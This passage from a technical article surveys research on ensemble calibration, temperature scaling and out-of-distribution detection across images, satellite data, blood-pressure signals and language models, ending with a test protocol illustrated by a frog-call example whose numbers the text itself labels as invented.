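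Most research that favours calibrating the whole ensemble used test data similar to the training data, so it conflicts less with this result than it seems to. In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) tested ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-100. The best temperature was always lower for the ensemble than for its members, a sign of the same underconfidence that led Rahaman and Thiery to calibrate after averaging.

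Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested a compromise on images, molecules, tables and news articles. It applies one shared temperature to every member, chosen for the averaged prediction. On CIFAR-10, the shared temperature improved the ensemble's calibration, whereas separate temperatures worsened it despite improving each member's. The benefit of the shared temperature was often modest, and on the molecules it could raise ECE.

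The order of temperature scaling and averaging sometimes makes little difference and sometimes matters a great deal. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports nearly the same log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 whether a shared temperature is applied before or after averaging. For a dataset of simulated cracks in materials, however, *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) reports that scaling before averaging was much worse than averaging without scaling. A team should therefore compute both versions, which takes minutes once it has stored the members' logits.

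Roschewitz and colleagues found another correction that works for single models but not for ensembles. They added unrelated photographs of textures to the data for fitting the temperature, with equal probability for every label as the target. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well on most tasks. For single models, this improved calibration under shift, even on medical scans, but often made it somewhat worse on familiar data. For ensembles, it often worsened calibration on both shifted and familiar data.

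This is probably because any confidence about a texture counts as an error, which raises the fitted temperature and makes the model less confident about everything. That helps a single model that would be overconfident at a new site. But averaging has already lowered an ensemble's confidence, so lowering it again can make the ensemble underconfident.

### An order of work for a fixed budget

Suppose a camera-trap team has a fixed amount of computing power and some money for labelling, and it plans to use its classifier at new sites. The evidence suggests the following order.

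1. Set aside a small calibration set that no ensemble member trains on. Fredsgaard and Schmidt usually got the best results with 1–5% of the data, because a larger set takes too many examples away from training. A common set also lets the team test the whole ensemble. If the fitted temperature changes a lot from one random half of the set to the other, the set is too small.

2. Put computing power into the checkpoint before adding ensemble members. If the hardware can run four copies of a medium-sized network, one large network is probably the better use of it. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt are sensible candidates, since Corso and colleagues found that only these two architectures clearly improved shift robustness on satellite images and tumour slides. The largest transformer was also the least sensitive to its training settings, which saves tuning. If a smaller network trained from scratch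 does as well on familiar photographs, the pretraining images may be too unlike the task, as with the retinal scans. The team should then try another checkpoint.

3. Spend the labelling money after choosing the checkpoint, because a pretrained model can help select the photographs. Tran and colleagues labelled the images for which the model's top two probabilities were closest. On four datasets, this needed 10% to 38% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy. Without pretraining it gave no benefit. If most of the selected photographs come from one camera or are too blurred for an expert to label, the team should limit how many it takes from each source.

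4. Train the final layer before the rest, or mix the original weights back in after fine-tuning, to keep the robustness that the team chose the checkpoint for. The warning sign is accuracy that rises on familiar cameras while it falls on unseen ones.

5. Use the remaining computing power for about three ensemble members, from different checkpoints if possible. Decide when to stop training by watching the ensemble's loss instead of each member's. In all four of Fredsgaard and Schmidt's tasks, this lowered the ensemble's error, because slight overfitting by the members did less harm once their predictions were averaged. If the team can only afford to run about one network per photograph, BatchEnsemble in the last layers is an alternative. An average that does no better than its best member on unseen cameras means that the members are too similar or that one of them is too weak.

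6. Calibrate for the place where the classifier will work. For new sites, fit a temperature to each member and then average. For the same cameras as before, average first. If the budget allowed only one model, add some unrelated images to the calibration set. Confidence well below accuracy at unseen sites means that the correction has gone too far, which is most likely if the members were already underconfident. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ensembling combined with data augmentation harmed calibration, so a team that trained with MixUp should look for this first.

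7. Choose the OOD detection score last, because every earlier step can change the logits. Tran and colleagues recommend the Mahalanobis distance where the number of classes makes it affordable. Otherwise they suggest the maximum logit for a single model and entropy for an ensemble. The team should compare the ensemble with its best single member on species left out of training, letting each use its best score. If the single network has the higher AUROC, it can do the filtering while the ensemble supplies the labels.

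## Testing whether the gains hold on a new task

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers that sort photographs into a fixed list of categories. Ensembling often helps on satellite images, medical signals and text too, but good calibration on familiar data does not reliably predict good calibration under shift. In language models, the training that makes answers more accurate often makes confidence less reliable. A team with a new kind of data therefore needs to test whether the gains hold on that data.

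### Satellite images

Foundation models for satellite imagery are meant to serve many tasks, sensors and regions. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues searched 152 papers on such models and found none that reported a calibration measure. In August 2026 they published their own measurements in *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*.

They compared eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs and one with untrained filters. They froze each network and trained only a small new part on top of it. Four datasets required one label per image and five required a label for every pixel. The team tested the models on clean images and on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five levels, though it left cloud out of the pixel-labelling tests. The last three columns give average ECE on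 the four classification datasets at level 3:

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Cloud | Sensor noise | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.847 | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.839 | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| None | 0.739 | 0.039 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

On clean images, the network with untrained filters was about as well calibrated as the others but 10 points less accurate. Under cloud, the average accuracy of the 16 networks fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and nearly every network became overconfident.

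To see whether the best networks stayed the best, the team used Kendall's τ. For every pair of networks, one checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ disagree,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The accuracy rankings on clean images and under level-3 cloud had a τ of 0.39, so about 70% of pairs kept their order. For ECE, τ was 0.07, or about 54% of pairs, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all on clean images (0.064) and the lowest under level-3 cloud (0.09). Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised its ECE under cloud by 0.069, which suggests that the model was underconfident before scaling.

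Clean ECEs all lay between 0.020 and 0.064, so chance may explain part of their order. But the ECE rankings under level-3 and level-5 cloud agreed well (τ = 0.72), so some networks are better calibrated than others under cloud, and identifying them requires testing under cloud.

Training on 1% of the data instead of 75% had a similar effect. The accuracy ranking stayed mostly the same (τ = 0.75), while the ECE ranking changed much more (τ = 0.28). On the pixel-labelling tasks, τ was 0.22 for accuracy and −0.33 for calibration. A developer with few labels can therefore get some help from published accuracy rankings, but very little from calibration rankings.

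Pretraining on satellite images gave no advantage on clean images or in accuracy under shift, and the networks pretrained this way had higher average ECE than the others in all 15 combinations of corruption and level. One possible reason is that their embeddings changed less when the image deteriorated. If cloud hides a field but the embedding barely changes, the final layer stays about as confident as before. The evidence for this is correlational, and one satellite network, Panopticon, had stable embeddings without being especially overconfident. The two groups also differed in architecture, size and augmentation, so the type of pretraining image may not be the cause. Lehmann and colleagues note that *EarthShift*, a benchmark with real changes of place, sensor and date, also found no robustness advantage from satellite pretraining.

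Ensembles lowered ECE under cloud for most networks, but much of the error remained. This was a weak test of ensembling because the five members shared one frozen network and differed only in their final layers. A Gaussian process layer roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Sending the least confident 10% of images to a person gave almost no gain under severe corruption.

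Results under the harshest conditions may overstate the problem, because at level 5 cloud covers the whole image and the right response would often be to reject it. The study also leaves open whether fine-tuning the whole network would help.

### When the output is a number

A model that estimates blood pressure outputs a number rather than a class. Its accuracy is usually measured by the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the true value. The model can also output an interval to indicate its confidence. If it is calibrated, 95% of its 95% intervals contain the true value.

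Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, scored such intervals with the Winkler score. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ that should miss with probability $\alpha$,

$$W = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance from the true value to the interval, or 0 if the interval contains it. Lower is better. Suppose a 95% interval runs from 110 to 140 mmHg. If the true pressure is 130, the score is 30. If it is 145, the score is 30 + 40 × 5 = 230. An interval from 100 to 150 would have scored 50 in both cases. The score rewards narrow intervals but penalizes misses heavily.

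The team trained networks on pulse signals from 1,158 surgical patients, recorded with a light sensor on the skin, and tested them on four outside datasets. Some networks predicted only blood pressure, while others also predicted a variance for each estimate. The team compared ensembles of five networks against Monte Carlo dropout.

For networks that predicted a variance, ensembling cut the error in systolic pressure from 12.8 to 12.3 mmHg on familiar data. On PPGBP, a set of very short recordings from people with cardiovascular disease, it cut the error from 19.3 to 16.8 mmHg. An ensemble was best, or statistically tied with the best method, on three of the four outside datasets. Dropout did better on the fourth, BCG, a laboratory dataset of 40 mostly healthy people.

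Single networks again became overconfident under shift. From familiar data to PPGBP, their error rose by about half, but their predicted uncertainty rose by only 15%. Disagreement among ensemble members rose much more, from 4.0 to 10.7 mmHg. On PPGBP, at least, ensembling improved both accuracy and the quality of the intervals. The Winkler score for roughly 95% intervals, where lower is better, was 131 for the ensemble and 193 for the single network.

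Unlike in the satellite results, recalibration on familiar patients also helped on most of the outside data. The uncertainty estimates before recalibration were very different, though. One kind of network without a predicted variance gave an uncertainty of about 1 mmHg when its average error was 12.5 mmHg, so almost any widening was an improvement. For ensembles of such networks, two of the three corrections sometimes made the intervals much worse on PPGBP.

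Moulaeifard and colleagues computed confidence intervals for their comparisons by resampling short segments of signal. The intervals for BCG are probably too narrow, because its 3,063 segments come from only 40 people and segments from one person resemble each other. The study did not test pretraining or the amount of training data, and its "OOD" datasets all contain inputs that the model should handle.

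### Text and time series

Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library for measuring uncertainty, fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive. They tested it on 872 reviews:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Average AUROC for OOD detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 92.55 | 0.05 | 70.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.55 | 0.05 | 72.2 |
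| Three final layers, averaged | 93.00 | 0.04 | 74.8 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to four more reviews classified correctly. The gain in AUROC is more interesting, since the three members shared one fine-tuned network and training them took little extra computation. But the "near-OOD" texts were opinions about things other than films, and these opinions still have a correct sentiment label. The average AUROC combines results for these texts with results for texts that have nothing to do with sentiment, so it doesn't show how well the ensemble detects inputs that the classifier should reject.

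Ensembling did not always help in the library's other tests. On at least five of eight time-series datasets, an ensemble of four networks was less accurate than a single one. Most of the drops in accuracy were 2 points or less.

In another test, Lafage and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned three vision transformers separately. Averaging them raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.2% and near-OOD AUROC from 78.0% to 78.8%, but also raised ECE from 0.01 to 0.03. Temperature scaling returned ECE to 0.01 and AUROC to 78.0%, leaving only the gain in accuracy.

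### What the properties mean for free text

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so the probability of one particular sentence is not its confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning, and use the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. For example, if seven of ten answers name the jaguar as the largest cat in the Americas, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.7. If the model is calibrated, answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage can give a different number, so researchers have to specify which measure they use.

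OOD detection is harder to define without a list of labels. For an assistant with a narrow job, such as booking campsites, an unfamiliar input can be a request outside that job, as in the chatbot test for Plex. For a general assistant, it might be a question that has no answer or that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and the model should decline. Good results on one of these tests don't imply good results on the other.

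### Does scale improve calibration?

Whether the gains hold on a new task depends on how the model expresses its confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) asked models of different sizes to state their confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell as size increased, but the median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, so the improvement came from higher accuracy rather than more cautious answers.

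The correction also depended on the task. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the best temperature was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. A temperature fitted on the science questions would have left the model badly overconfident on TruthfulQA.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters could be well calibrated after pretraining alone if they answered in a word or a sentence, so this kind of calibration doesn't require a large model. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) instead studied whether a model is as uncertain about its own writing as it is about human writing. In theory, this calibration error should shrink in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.10 for stories and −0.33 for programming problems, and the measured trends were fairly close. At the predicted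 rates, a model ten times larger would have about 21% less error on stories and 53% less on code.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a pretrained language model further to follow instructions, a step called instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after this step. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points of ECE.

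Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation, though they have proved only part of it. Suppose a model gives its main answer 70% of the time on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Making that answer slightly less likely would lower the pretraining loss, so the model should learn this correction during pretraining if it is easy to learn. To apply it, the model must be able to predict its answer before it writes the first word. That is feasible for a short fact, but hard when the answer depends on reasoning that the model has not yet written. Consistent with this explanation, calibration broke down in their experiments both after instruction tuning and when models reasoned step by step.

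Fine-tuning can also make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. But the damage isn't universal. On creative writing tasks, *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) found no significant difference in calibration between base and instruction-tuned models.

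A model fine-tuned on a narrow task can be much worse calibrated on other tasks. After Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on easy science questions in the ordinary way, its accuracy on similar questions was 92.8% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.5%. On commonsense questions, its accuracy was about 21 points lower and its ECE about 19 points higher, which suggests that it stayed almost as confident while getting more answers wrong.

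Reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer therefore scores the same as declining to answer, which encourages guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that such training made models too confident in wrong answers, and argues that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Its method, which trains the two separately, kept the accuracy of standard training and improved calibration on mathematics and programming.

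Two other methods improved accuracy and calibration together. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) changed the training objective for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) read the model's confidence directly instead of asking the model to state it, so that ordinary gradient descent could minimize the calibration loss. Reinforcement learning therefore need not damage calibration if calibration is one of the training goals. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

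### Sampling and combining answers

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested whether repeated sampling helps to identify wrong answers. They used three reasoning models on 17 tasks and compared the model's stated confidence, the agreement among its answers, and the average of the two. AUROC here is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one:

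| Signal | Samples | Mathematics (%) | Other sciences (%) | Humanities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Both | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Both | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

Two samples with both signals did better than eight samples with either signal alone, which matters because every sample requires a full chain of reasoning. The gains were smaller outside mathematics, and on law questions even eight samples with both signals reached only 68.1%.

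AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so these results show that sampling helps a user decide which answers to check, but the scores themselves still need calibration.

*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) combined several language models by learning from their patterns of agreement. The resulting probabilities were better calibrated than the models' own confidence. Since the method is trained on labelled examples, some of the gain may come from fitting the probabilities to those examples. Comparing it with a single recalibrated model would show how much the additional models contribute.

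### Guessing instead of declining

A capable model may still answer when it should decline. One measure of this is the guess rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus refusals. It ignores the model's confidence, so it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first answers every question with a stated confidence of 60%, so its guess rate is 100% and its ECE is zero. The second declines 39 questions, gets one wrong and states 70% confidence for every answer. Its guess rate is 2.5%, but its ECE is about 0.28 because it is right on 98% of the questions it answers.

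Training for calibration may not reduce guessing. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. A simple reward that encourages honest confidence is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If a guess has a 20% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.45 for reporting 90% confidence, 0.04 for reporting 20%, and 0 for declining with a confidence of zero. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by guessing and reporting 20% confidence. A developer who wants the model to decline instead has to penalize wrong answers more heavily.

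### A test protocol

Suppose the camera-trap team adds sound recorders and wants to identify frogs by their calls. It has a new training recipe and wants to know whether the recipe improves reliability. The same protocol works for other outputs with suitable measures:

| Output | Accuracy | Calibration | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class | Share of correct labels | ECE and Brier score | Classes missing from the list |
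| A number | Mean absolute error | Winkler score and share of intervals that contain the truth | Signals from a faulty sensor |
| Free text | Share of answers with the right meaning | ECE of sampled or stated confidence | Requests outside the job, or questions without an answer |

1. Match the baseline for compute. If the recipe takes twice as many training updates, the baseline gets twice as many too. An ensemble of four competes with one network that takes about as much computation to run as all four. Both sides get the same number of tuning trials.

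2. Train several seeds. With the 2.5-point standard deviation seen at new sites on the *WILDS* camera traps, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods is about ±5.7 points with three seeds each, ±3.6 with five and ±2.3 with ten.

3. Use at least two real shifts. The frog team could test on new wetlands and on a new model of recorder. Artificial noise is a useful addition, but the networks that cope best with it may not be the ones that cope best with a new microphone.

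4. Include near and far unfamiliar inputs. Calls from frog species left out of all training are near, and engines and human speech are far. The detection score stays the same for both methods.

5. Report each property separately, with an interval. Recordings from one wetland resemble each other, so the team should resample whole wetlands when it computes intervals, just as a medical team should resample patients.

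6. Keep the shifted test sets closed until every choice is final. The team can use a separate group of wetlands to choose settings, temperatures and detection thresholds. If it looks at the test results and then changes the recipe, it needs new test data.

The following numbers are invented. They are averages over five seeds for each method:

| Measure | Baseline | New recipe | Change (95% interval) |
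|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar wetlands | 0.86 | 0.87 | +0.01 (0.00 to +0.02) |
| Accuracy, new wetlands | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 (+0.02 to +0.08) |
| Accuracy, new recorder | 0.74 | 0.77 | +0.03 (+0.01 to +0.05) |
| ECE, familiar wetlands | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| ECE, new wetlands | 0.18 | 0.08 | −0.10 (−0.13 to −0.07) |
| ECE, new recorder | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.07 (−0.10 to −0.04) |
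| AUROC, new frog species | 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.08 (−0.11 to −0.05) |
| AUROC, engines and speech | 0.92 | 0.94 | +0.02 (+0.01 to +0.03) |

To get one overall score, the team could average familiar accuracy, mean shifted accuracy, 1 minus mean ECE, and mean AUROC. The baseline would score (0.86 + 0.72 + 0.88 + 0.85) / 4 = 0.83 and the new recipe (0.87 + 0.76 + 0.94 + 0.82) / 4 = 0.85, so the recipe passes on average.

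The intervention fails the test for a joint improvement. Accuracy on shifted data and calibration both improve, but the AUROC for new frog species falls by 0.08, and the whole interval for the change lies below zero. Given one call from a familiar species and one from an unlisted species, the detector now ranks them in the wrong order in 30 of 100 pairs, up from 22. If the survey is meant to find species nobody has recorded there before, the team should keep the baseline.
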